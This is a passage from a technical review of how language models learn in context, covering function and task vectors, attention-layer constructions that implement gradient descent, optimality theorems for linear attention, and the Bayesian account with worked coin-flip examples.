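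The capitals vector might simply make capital cities in general more likely. "Kenya" already makes words related to Kenya more likely, and Nairobi belongs to both groups. When Todd and colleagues decoded the capitals vector directly into words, the top results were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then built substitute vectors that decoded to the same top 100 words. The substitute for capitals still reached 58.1%, although the result varied a lot between runs, while the one for antonyms reached only 4.8%, against 48.2% for the real vector. Boosting likely answers may therefore explain much of the capitals result, but not the antonyms result. Function vectors also lose most of their effect in late layers, where simply boosting certain words should still work.

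*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares, task by task, how well task vectors steer a model and how well they can be decoded. In an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model, the vector for giving a word's first letter worked every time, but direct decoding scored only 0.08. For reversing the sentiment of a text, decoding scored 1.00, but the vector worked only 36% of the time. Decoding a vector is therefore a poor way to predict its effect on the model.

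Function vectors can also be added and subtracted, up to a point. Take a list of countries and the task of naming the capital of the last one. Todd and colleagues built a vector for this from three simpler tasks:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{copy last}} + v_{\text{capital of first}} - v_{\text{copy first}}$$

In GPT-J, the composed vector scored 60%, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from examples of the full task and 32% for the model given ten such examples. Surprisingly, the composed vector beat the examples on three of the eight tasks tested. It did much worse on others, such as translating the last item into French, where it scored 6% and the model given examples scored 45%. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) found that adding the vectors of subtasks also approximates the vector of a more complex task in models that handle images as well as text.

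### How several examples become one vector

Neither of the 2023 papers explained how the network assembles the vector. The obvious guess is that each answer in the prompt picks up information from its own input, and the last token then collects the results. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested this guess in the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma-2. They blocked information flow between chosen positions by substituting activations from prompts of random words, then checked whether the remaining routes were enough to do the task.

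The simple scheme kept at least 85% of the model's accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on capitalisation and country-to-capital. For those two, the model also needed routes between one example and the next, which mostly carried information about the type of thing in the examples, such as the fact that the answers so far were cities. With these routes added, the circuits recovered at least 90% of the model's accuracy on ten-example prompts, and did the same in the 9- and 27-billion-weight versions of Gemma-2. The function-vector heads, found by Todd and colleagues' method, were mostly involved in the final collecting step.

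Bakalova and colleagues then changed what the last token collected. Substituting other correct examples of the same task made no difference, so these routes carry the task rather than the particular words. Substituting wrong pairs, such as "Canada: Beijing", ruined performance on four tasks. On the fifth, naming an athlete's sport, the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy, apparently because it needed to see only that people were paired with sports. The collecting heads also did not favour examples similar to the query, whereas an induction head doing approximate matching should.

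The links between examples matter most when some examples are ambiguous. "Put" is its own past tense, so "put: put" fits both the past-tense task and plain copying. When seven of ten examples were like this, the full model still scored 95%, but the simple scheme fell from 93% on ordinary prompts to 56%. Tampering with the ambiguous examples hardly mattered, so the model does not seem to depend on their taking on the right meaning from the clear ones. But accuracy dropped sharply when Bakalova and colleagues replaced the clear examples' activations with ones from a prompt where every example was clear, which removed the effect of the ambiguous examples on the clear ones. The network seems to strengthen or alter the signal from clear examples when others are ambiguous.

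*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* supports a similar account, in which each example contributes a small task signal, the signals roughly add up, and clear examples count for more. If so, a vector from a few examples should be noisy, and using more examples should reduce the noise. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) finds that vectors for the same task do vary less as the number of examples grows, and that the average of many such vectors works better than the individual ones.

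### Tasks that don't fit in one vector

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, proposed that a task vector acts like a single example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. They used this to predict where it should fail. Suppose the blend has an input part $\bar x$ and an answer part $\bar y$. In a simplified network with one attention layer and no softmax, the prediction for a query $x$ is proportional to

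$$\bar y\,(\bar x \cdot x)$$

This always points along $\bar y$, and the query can change only its length and sign. If a task works in both directions, sending $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, both answers must lie on the same line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Mapping $x$ to $y$ and back multiplies it by $c^2$, which must equal 1, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A single vector of this kind can therefore copy or negate, but it can't do any other two-way task.

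This theorem doesn't apply to language models, which have many nonlinear layers after the point where the vector enters, but its prediction still held. In LLaMA-7B, the vector for changing lower case to upper case scored 91%, and the one for the reverse scored 99%. On prompts that mixed the two, where the model had to switch the case of whatever letter it got, it scored 100% with examples and 55% with the vector. With the vector, it produced the right letter but more or less guessed the case. The vector did work on the predicted exceptions, copying (98%) and antonyms (73%, against 83% with examples), if one accepts that an antonym is something like a negation. The translation results are less clear because the model did poorly on the mixed version even with examples.

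A task vector can outperform a single real example. On changing word forms, LLaMA-13B scored 85.2% with a task vector and no examples, and 56.2% with one real example. The later version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* calls the vector a "representative" demonstration, which fits better than "like a single example".

Harder tasks give a single vector more trouble. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared several ways of replacing the examples. Their own method starts from an identity. If $u$ is a head's output on a prompt with examples, and $u'$ is what the output would be if the head couldn't see them, then

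$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $w$ is the share of attention that stays on the rest of the prompt and $b$ is what the head reads from the examples. A function vector only adds something fixed. The "task operator" also scales down the head's response to the current query, and it does this in every layer and at every position, using averages of $w$ and $b$ from earlier prompts. With Qwen3-8B, the results included:

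| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper case | 0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Translation | 0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Reversing | 0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Removing duplicates | 0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 90.8% |

The function vector's 57.0% on removing duplicates is unusually good. In Llama 3.1 8B it scored 2.3%, and the examples 37.5%.

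Part of the gap comes from where the operator is applied. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, limiting it to the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the separators, made no difference to translation but reduced accuracy on reversing from 39.1% to 7.8%. To reverse a sequence, the model has to treat each query token differently, and a vector at the last separator comes too late to affect how the model processed those tokens.

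A defender of task vectors can reply that the model still turns the examples into a compact summary, though not always a single vector. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) makes this point with a study built on 3,096 few-shot tasks. When Dong and colleagues inserted a separate vector at every arrow of a four-example prompt, accuracy on two-way tasks rose only from 70.4% with one vector to 72.5%. The task operator gives a much larger gain, but it stores numbers for every head in every layer, so it compresses the examples less. The claim that the model summarises the examples rules out fewer possibilities as the summary gets larger.

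### Triggering a known function or learning a new one

GPT-J learned the capital of the Netherlands in pretraining, before it was given any examples in a prompt. The capitals vector causes the model to use this knowledge, so Todd and colleagues describe function vectors as triggering a procedure rather than carrying it out. Nearly all the tasks in these experiments rely on what the model learned in pretraining. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model can build a vector for a function it did not encounter in training, or how it would do so.

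Small models trained from scratch show how the ability to pick out a task can develop. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention network, with an MLP on top, on three tasks that each labelled the same 64 classes of item differently. A prompt gave four labelled items and then a query that wasn't among them, so the network couldn't copy the answer. Accuracy rose in three steps. At first the network ignored the examples and scored 30–40%, about what guessing among three tasks would give. Then it began to attend to the labels but not the items they belonged to, and reached about 75%. Finally it joined each item to its label and reached 100%. The middle stage resembles Gemma-2's handling of athletes and sports, where knowing the kinds of words involved was enough. But even the finished network only chooses among three tasks stored in its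 weights.

Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads in language models behave like induction heads earlier in training and change later. They found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. Dong and colleagues offer a possible reason why task vectors form. In their simplified networks, the vectors didn't improve predictions under normal conditions, but they helped when training randomly dropped some tokens, because the arrows then held a backup of the missing examples. Language models often train without such dropping, so it is uncertain whether anything similar happens in them.

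*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) comes closer to a new function. It studies off-by-one addition, in which every sum in the examples is one too high, so 1 + 1 = 3. A model is unlikely to have seen much of this in training. The study attributes the ability to "function induction" heads, which work with previous-token heads much as ordinary induction heads do, but pass on the extra step of adding one instead of a word. The same mechanism contributed to a cipher task and to addition in base 8. This is good evidence that a model can combine functions in a new way, although addition and adding one are both familiar functions.

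A rule such as "multiply by 2.37" would be harder, because the model would have to work out the number from the examples before any vector could represent it.

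## Gradient descent in the forward pass: the weight constructions

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs 1 → 2.37 and 2 → 4.74, followed by the query 3. On the gradient-descent account, the transformer's layers find the multiplier by fitting a small model to the examples. This model, which exists only in the transformer's internal vectors, is a line through the origin with an adjustable slope. Each layer improves the slope by one gradient-descent step, and the last layer outputs the line's value at 3.

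Two groups proposed this at about the same time. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, suggested that Transformers may rediscover standard statistical methods, including gradient descent. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed specifically that Transformers perform gradient descent on a loss the network builds from its context. They suspected that something similar happens in language models, but expected their results on simplified networks to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

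Both groups began with weight constructions, which show that a Transformer can run such an algorithm but not that training produces one that does.

### One gradient step in one attention layer

The construction by von Oswald and colleagues is short enough to give in full. The prompt contains $N$ examples, each with an input vector $x_i$ and a target $y_i$. The small model predicts $Wx$, and its squared loss on the examples is

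$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2$$

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\nabla L(W) = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

An attention layer can't store a new $W$, because its weights are fixed, but it can change the vector at each position. That turns out to be enough. After the step, the small model's error on example $i$ is

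$$(W+\Delta W)x_i - y_i \;=\; Wx_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$$

The right-hand side has the old $W$ but a different target. So instead of adding $\Delta W$ to the weights, the network can leave $W$ unchanged and subtract $\Delta W x_i$ from each target.

Now let the vector at position $j$ hold an input and its target, $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$. Linear self-attention is attention without the softmax, so each score multiplies its value directly:

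$$e_j \;\leftarrow\; e_j + W_O\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_V e_i)\,\bigl((W_K e_i)\cdot(W_Q e_j)\bigr)$$

The construction uses these matrices, where $I$ is the identity and $W_0$ holds the small model's starting weights:

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_O = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I$$

The keys and queries keep only the inputs, so the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i\cdot x_j$. The value at position $i$ is $(0,\; W_0x_i - y_i)$, which is the small model's error on that example. The layer therefore leaves the first slot at position $j$ unchanged and turns the second into

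$$y_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)\,(x_i\cdot x_j) \;=\; y_j - \Delta W x_j$$

This is the rewritten target. The query $x_q$ has no target, so its second slot starts at $-W_0x_q$, and the layer changes it to $-(W_0+\Delta W)x_q$. Multiplying by −1 at the end gives the small model's prediction after one step of gradient descent. Another layer with the same weights performs another step.

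As an example, take the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with targets 2 and 3, the query (1, 1), and starting weights of zero. The weights that fit both examples are (2, 3), so the right answer is 5. With a step size of 1, the second slots develop like this:

| | Example (1, 0) | Example (0, 1) | Query (1, 1) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
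| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −3.75 | 3.75 |
| After layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −4.375 | 4.375 |

Each example has a score of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so the first layer halves both targets. The query has a score of 1 with both, so it receives −½(2 + 3). Each later layer halves the remaining targets again. With a step size of 2, the first layer reduces both targets to zero and brings the prediction to 5.

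This shortcut works because the two inputs are perpendicular and equally long. Suppose the second input is (1, 1) instead, which makes its target 5. One step from zero then gives weights proportional to 2·(1, 0) + 5·(1, 1) = (7, 5), and no step size turns (7, 5) into (2, 3). The network can take more steps, or it can use preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the step by a matrix. In this case, the inverse of $\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ does the job:

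$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}7\\5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

The trouble is that this matrix depends on the examples, while a layer's weights are the same for every prompt.

Unlike an ordinary Transformer, the construction has no softmax. It also excludes the query from the keys and values, because the query's own slot would otherwise disturb later steps. It also puts an input and its target in the same vector, whereas a language model receives "Peru" and "Lima" as separate tokens.

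### Linear attention and fast weights

The idea of a network that writes temporary weights for itself is older than the Transformer. Without the softmax, one can regroup the terms of attention as

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q) = \Bigl(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Bigr)\,q$$

The matrix in brackets doesn't depend on the query. Each token adds a term to the matrix, which then acts on the query like an ordinary layer of weights. Schmidhuber described such temporary "fast weights" in 1992, and in 2021 Schlag and colleagues showed that linear self-attention is equivalent to them. In the construction above, with starting weights of zero, the fast-weight matrix times $W_O$ is $-\Delta W$, which is the small model's updated weights with the sign reversed.

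Schlag and colleagues also designed a variant of attention with an error-correcting rule. Before storing a new key-value pair, it subtracts from the value whatever the matrix already returns for that key. Plain linear attention skips this step, so it stores a repeated pair twice at full strength. Von Oswald and colleagues instead get the correction from a second layer, which works only with the errors that remain after the first.

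### An induction head as copying plus one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one extra attention layer, with or without the softmax, can copy each target into the same vector as its input, and they pointed out the resemblance to induction heads. A previous-token head does the same kind of copying, and adding a gradient step after it produces an induction head.

Take the sequence *a b a c a b a* again. After the previous-token head has done its work, every position from the second onwards holds a pair, with the previous token as input and the current token as target. Let each token be a vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, so that the product of two tokens is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. The small model's job is to predict the next token from the current one. Starting from zero, one gradient step on the six pairs predicts

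$$\frac{\eta}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} y_i\,(x_i\cdot a) = \frac{\eta}{6}\,(2b + c)$$

after the final *a*. Only the three pairs with *a* as input count, and their targets are *b*, *c* and *b*, just as in an induction head. The matrices need one change. The keys still read the input slot, which holds the previous token, but the query has to read the current token.

With a step size of 2, the output is ⅔*b* + ⅓*c*, the frequencies with which *b* and *c* followed *a*. But the same step size is wrong for *b*, because *a* came next both times *b* occurred, yet the layer would give *a* a score of only ⅔. Further steps would fix this, but the softmax fixes it in one layer by dividing by the total weight of all the matches. An ordinary induction head therefore corresponds to a gradient step whose size depends on the number of matches.

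For a single layer that starts from zero, "gradient descent" and "weighted copying" describe the same arithmetic. Their predictions differ only for deeper networks, where a second gradient step, unlike a second round of copying, reduces the influence of examples that the small model already fits.

### Softmax attention as a kernel method

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, extended the construction to softmax attention and to classification, where the answer is one of several classes. They used the same kind of loss as language models do. If the small model starts from zero, all classes are equally likely at first, and one gradient step gives them the scores

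$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

where $y_i$ has a 1 in the place of example $i$'s class. (The step also adds the same amount to every class, which makes no difference to the probabilities.)

The next move is to replace $x_i\cdot x_q$ with a kernel, a measure of similarity that equals the product of two vectors of features. The method is then gradient descent on a linear model of those features. For the Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$ and inputs of length 1,

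$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_q\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\,e^{\,x_i\cdot x_q/\sigma^2}$$

The last factor is the exponential in softmax attention. The softmax also divides by the sum of these exponentials over the examples. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this division as a "context-adaptive learning rate", with a smaller step when many examples lie close to the query.

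This stretches the comparison with gradient descent, because every query has its own step size. A learner normally chooses a step size before it gets the query, then uses one fitted model for all queries. It is at least as natural to call the formula a weighted vote, in which each example votes for its own class and nearby examples count for more. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged that a single layer of their own construction could similarly be described as "kernel smoothing", but argued that this view is too limited because deeper networks can take several steps.

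They also approximated linear attention with softmax heads. For a small score $z$, $e^z$ is roughly $1 + z$, so if two heads have opposite scores, subtracting one exponential from the other cancels the 1. With scores of 0.1 and −0.1, the difference is 0.2003, compared with 0.2 for a linear head. The approximation gets worse as the scores grow.

### Curves instead of straight lines

So far, except with the Gaussian kernel, the small model has been linear in the inputs, which rules out most interesting tasks. MLPs can remove this limit. If an MLP turns each input $x$ into a vector of features $m(x)$ before the attention layer, then the same construction performs gradient descent on

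$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W m(x_i) - y_i\rVert^2$$

With the features 1, $x$ and $x^2$, for example, the small model can fit any parabola. The features are in the Transformer's weights, so they have to come from training, and the prompt only determines how to combine them.

Attention can also compute the features. In Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, the first layers multiply entries together to build powers of $x$, or the pieces of a spline, a curve made of polynomials joined end to end. They use ReLU in place of the softmax, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A final linear attention layer then predicts

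$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,m(x_i)^\top\Bigr)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,m(x_q)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $m(x)m(x)^\top$ over the whole distribution of inputs. This is one preconditioned step from zero. With many examples, their own average comes close to $\Sigma$, and the prediction approaches the least-squares fit. With few examples it can be well off. The number of layers doesn't depend on the accuracy required, unlike in constructions that take many small steps.

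### Ridge regression and other losses

Akyürek and colleagues kept the softmax and left inputs and targets in separate tokens. Their construction, which Gan and colleagues' survey describes, chains simple operations such as moving and multiplying numbers. One Transformer layer can carry out each operation, and together they give a gradient step for ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the squared error to discourage large weights. However, one step on a single example takes several layers, while the linear construction handles all the examples in one.

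Ridge regression also has an exact solution:

$$w = \Bigl(\sum_i x_ix_i^\top + \lambda I\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_i x_iy_i$$

The hard part is inverting the matrix. Akyürek and colleagues used the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse when one example's $x_ix_i^\top$ is added to the matrix:

$$(A + xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1}x}$$

A fixed number of layers can perform one such update, and each further example requires more layers. The vectors need room for about $d^2$ numbers, where $d$ is the length of an input, because they have to hold a matrix.

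In the worked example with $\lambda = 1$, the inverse starts as the identity. The input (1, 0) reduces its first diagonal entry to ½, and (0, 1) reduces the second to ½. Multiplying by $\sum_i x_iy_i$ = (2, 3) gives weights of (1, 1.5) and a prediction of 2.5. One plain gradient step of size 1 also gave 2.5, so an experimenter with only this prompt couldn't tell which method a network was using.

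Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) give a more general construction in *Transformers as Statisticians*. Every position in their network carries an explicit copy of the small model's weights, $\hat w$. A head's query contains $\hat w$ and its keys contain $x_i$ and $y_i$, so its scores can depend on both the prediction $\hat w\cdot x_i$ and the target. They too replaced the softmax with ReLU. Adding the scores of several ReLU heads approximates the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. The heads use $x_i as the value, so their sum over the examples approximates the gradient.

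This works for any convex loss with a reasonably smooth derivative. A network with $L+1$ layers can approximate $L$ steps of gradient descent, using the extra layer to compute the prediction. The error grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The squared loss needs few heads because its derivative is a straight line. The logistic loss, a standard choice for two-way classification, needs more heads for greater accuracy. Bai and colleagues also covered the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and gradient descent on small two-layer neural networks. For these networks, the prompt also shapes the features, but the errors can grow exponentially with depth.

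They describe the number of layers as mild, but it can be large by practical standards. For ridge regression, a sufficient number is

$$\bigl\lceil 2\kappa \log(B/\varepsilon)\bigr\rceil + 1$$

where $B$ is the largest prediction the theorem allows for, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, and $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the inputs spread out in different directions. With $\kappa = 10$ and an error of a thousandth of $B$, this comes to 140 layers. The largest model that Olsson and colleagues studied had 40. Cheaper constructions may exist, but plain gradient descent is a slow method for a network of fixed depth when inputs are very uneven.

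### Choosing an algorithm from the prompt

A statistician would use a larger ridge penalty for noisier data. In the setting that Bai and colleagues considered, the best penalty is proportional to the variance of the noise, so it is 25 times as large for prompts with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 as for prompts with one of 0.1.

They constructed a network that chooses the ridge penalty itself. It splits the examples into a training part and a validation part, and runs ridge regression with several penalties in parallel on the training part. It then measures each version's error on the validation part and predicts with the best one, or with a blend of those that did nearly as well. The selection takes three layers. With enough examples, the network's predictions are nearly as good as those of the best possible predictor, which would weigh the penalties according to Bayes' rule.

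Another construction first uses one attention layer with six heads to check whether the targets are all 0 or 1. If they are, the network performs logistic regression, and for continuous targets it almost always performs ordinary linear regression.

Bai and colleagues also trained a single Transformer on prompts at both noise levels. It came close to the best possible error on each, and it beat ridge regression with any one fixed penalty. So trained networks can adapt their method to the prompt. But the result doesn't show that this Transformer held back some examples for validation, because a network that weighed the two noise levels by Bayes' rule would behave much the same.

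### When one gradient step is the best a layer can do

Training might lead a layer to implement a better algorithm than gradient descent. In 2023, three groups examined this possibility in the simplest case, a single layer of linear self-attention trained on random regression problems. Each prompt has its own weight vector $w$, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The inputs $x$ are also Gaussian, and the targets are $w\cdot x$, with or without noise.

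Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that if the inputs vary equally in all directions, every choice of weights with the lowest possible loss performs one step of plain gradient descent from zero. Ridge regression would be the best possible predictor, but the layer can't compute it, because it requires inverting a matrix that depends on the prompt and the layer can only multiply and add. Since the data have the same distribution after any rotation, treating some directions differently doesn't help. The closest the layer can get to ridge regression, on average, is a multiple of $\sum_i y_ix_i$.

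Without noise, the best prediction from $n$ examples with inputs of length $d$ is

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

This is a step of size $n/(n+d+1)$, which is smaller when there are fewer examples. The layer's squared error is $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of what it would be if it always predicted zero. With ten examples and $d = 10$, that is 52%, although ten noiseless examples determine $w$ completely. On the worked example, where the right answer is 5, the optimal layer predicts 1. It is optimal in the sense that no other single layer of this kind does better on average, but its error can still be large.

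Mahankali and colleagues got the same result, except that the step size may differ, for non-linear targets such as the outputs of random neural networks, provided that rotating the inputs or flipping the signs of the targets leaves the distribution unchanged. The layer performs a step of linear regression even when linear regression is the wrong method, probably because its architecture can compute little else. I would therefore be careful about treating these theorems as evidence that training favours gradient descent in networks that can implement more algorithms.

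If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer uses a preconditioned step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, showed that it multiplies the step in a direction with variance $\lambda_i$ by

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With variances of 4 and 1 and ten examples, the factors are about 0.20 and 0.63. As the number of examples grows, they approach the inverse variances, ¼ and 1. The second term in the denominator works rather like a ridge penalty, since it shrinks the answer when there are few examples.

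The results so far identify which weights give the lowest loss, but training might never reach them. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that training does reach them under strong assumptions. They assumed that training proceeds in infinitely small steps on an unlimited supply of prompts, and that the starting weights have a special form and are not too large.

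| Result | Inputs | Task weights $w$ | Noise | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | Equal variance | Equal variance | Yes | Every optimum is one plain step |
| Mahankali and colleagues | Covariance $\Sigma$ | Covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ | Yes | Every optimum is one step preconditioned by $\Sigma^{-1}$ |
| Ahn and colleagues | Covariance $\Sigma$ | Equal variance | No | One preconditioned step with shrinkage is an optimum |
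| Zhang and colleagues | Covariance $\Sigma$ | Equal variance | No | Training reaches that optimum from suitable starting weights |

Zhang and colleagues also worked out how such a layer fails. Its preconditioner is fixed in its weights, so it reflects the training prompts rather than the current one. Suppose $d = 10$, the inputs vary equally in all directions, and every training prompt had ten examples. As the number of examples in a new prompt grows without limit, the layer's prediction approaches only 48% of the correct value, because the layer still shrinks its predictions by an amount suited to short prompts. If all the inputs are twice as large as in training, even a layer trained on very long prompts predicts four times the correct value. Least squares run on the prompt's examples would make neither mistake. Training on prompts with varied input distributions doesn't solve the problem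 for a single linear layer, although larger softmax networks did better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

For deeper networks, much less is certain. Ahn and colleagues proved that $L$ linear layers with weights of a restricted form perform exactly $L$ preconditioned steps. Beyond two layers, though, they could only identify critical points, places where the loss is flat and training could come to rest, without proving that these are the best solutions. When they relaxed the restriction, one critical point matched a method that von Oswald and colleagues had introduced as GD++ to describe their trained networks. In GD++, each layer also transforms the inputs:

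$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

Here the columns of $X$ are the example inputs. If $XX^\top$ has a strength of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the inputs shrink to 0.6 and 0.9 of their size in those directions. The strengths become 1.44 and 0.81, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, which lets later steps converge faster.

Sharing weights between layers changes the optimum again. *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis (Ott, 2025), analysed two linear layers with identical weights and inputs of length 2. With fewer than 15 examples per prompt, the best preconditioner only rescales the gradient. With 15 or more, it also rotates the gradient, so the small model no longer moves straight down the slope of its loss.

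## Bayesian inference: working out which task the prompt comes from

Where the gradient-descent account starts from the examples in the prompt, the Bayesian account starts from the tasks behind the training data. A network trained on text from many tasks can treat the prompt as evidence about which of them produced it. It weighs each task by how well it fits, then averages the tasks' predictions using those weights:

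$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid \text{prompt}, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a task, and the prior $p(\theta)$ is how common that task was in training. The posterior $p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$ is the task's weight given the prompt. Averaging the predictions for each task using these weights gives the posterior predictive distribution.

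*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that language models learn from prompts in this way. One of its prompts gives the examples "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". Biographies often give a nationality after a name, so the examples suggest that the prompt is biographical text, and the model continues with "Polish".

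### Two trained coins, or every possible coin

Suppose a network trains on sequences of coin flips from just two coins, which land heads with probability 0.9 and 0.3 and turn up equally often. A new sequence begins with two heads:

| Coin | Prior | Probability of two heads | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The probability of a third head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

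Now suppose that every training sequence came from a new coin, whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After two heads, the best estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75. This calculation uses the add-one rule that Edelman and colleagues' networks approximated on Markov chains.

A predictor that knows only the trained coins is a memorising predictor. One that estimates the coin from the flips, and so also works on new coins, is a generalising predictor. Both follow Bayes' rule and differ only in their priors. The difference matters most for a coin that neither has met. If 60 of 100 flips are heads, the 0.3 coin is about 150,000 times as likely as the 0.9 coin to have produced them. The memorising predictor therefore gives heads a probability of 0.30, and more flips won't help. The generalising predictor gives 0.60.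 On the trained coins, however, the memorising predictor does better. (Which of the two a network learns depends largely on how many tasks it trains on.)

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small Transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins of every bias. Over 256 flips of a 0.2 or 0.8 coin, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the corresponding exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

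### Why training favours the posterior predictive distribution

Let $p(y)$ be how often the token $y$ follows a given prompt in the training distribution. If the text comes from a mixture of tasks, this is the posterior predictive probability. A model that assigns probabilities $q(y)$ has an expected loss of

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) \;=\; -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) \;+\; \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

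The sum that contains only $p$ does not depend on the model. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$. The posterior predictive distribution therefore has the lowest possible loss.

With the two trained coins, 84% of the sequences that start with two heads continue with a third. Predicting 0.84 gives an average loss of 0.440 nats. Choosing the more likely coin and predicting 0.9 gives 0.457, and the generalising predictor's 0.75 gives 0.463.

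The network can get this right without representing coins or applying Bayes' rule explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes in-context learning as "amortized" inference, because the network learns the computationally demanding rule once, during training, and then reuses it on each prompt.

The derivation identifies the best predictor, but a real network may not reach it. The derivation is also a weak guide to how a network handles unusual prompts, because mistakes on them add almost nothing to the average loss. This is a problem for explaining few-shot learning, since few documents look like a list of unrelated worked examples.

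### Xie and colleagues' theorem

Xie and colleagues studied unusual prompts directly. In their setting, each training document has a hidden "concept" that sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states in which each state depends on the one before and produces a token. In a biography, the states might be name, nationality and occupation.

A prompt joins independent examples of one concept, with a delimiter such as a new line between them. The joins are misleading because each could count as evidence for the wrong concept. In a biography, for example, an occupation usually follows "German", but in the prompt "Mahatma Gandhi" comes next.

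The proof compares the right concept $\theta^*$ with every wrong concept $\theta$. After $n$ examples, the ratio of their likelihoods is $\exp(n\,r_n)$, where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r_n$ settles below zero, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. For instance, if each example halves its relative weight, ten examples reduce it about a thousandfold. A sufficient condition is

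$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the evidence against $\theta$ in the $k$ tokens of an example, and the right side contains bounds on the harm done by the joins. If the inequality holds for every wrong concept, the model's top answer approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows.

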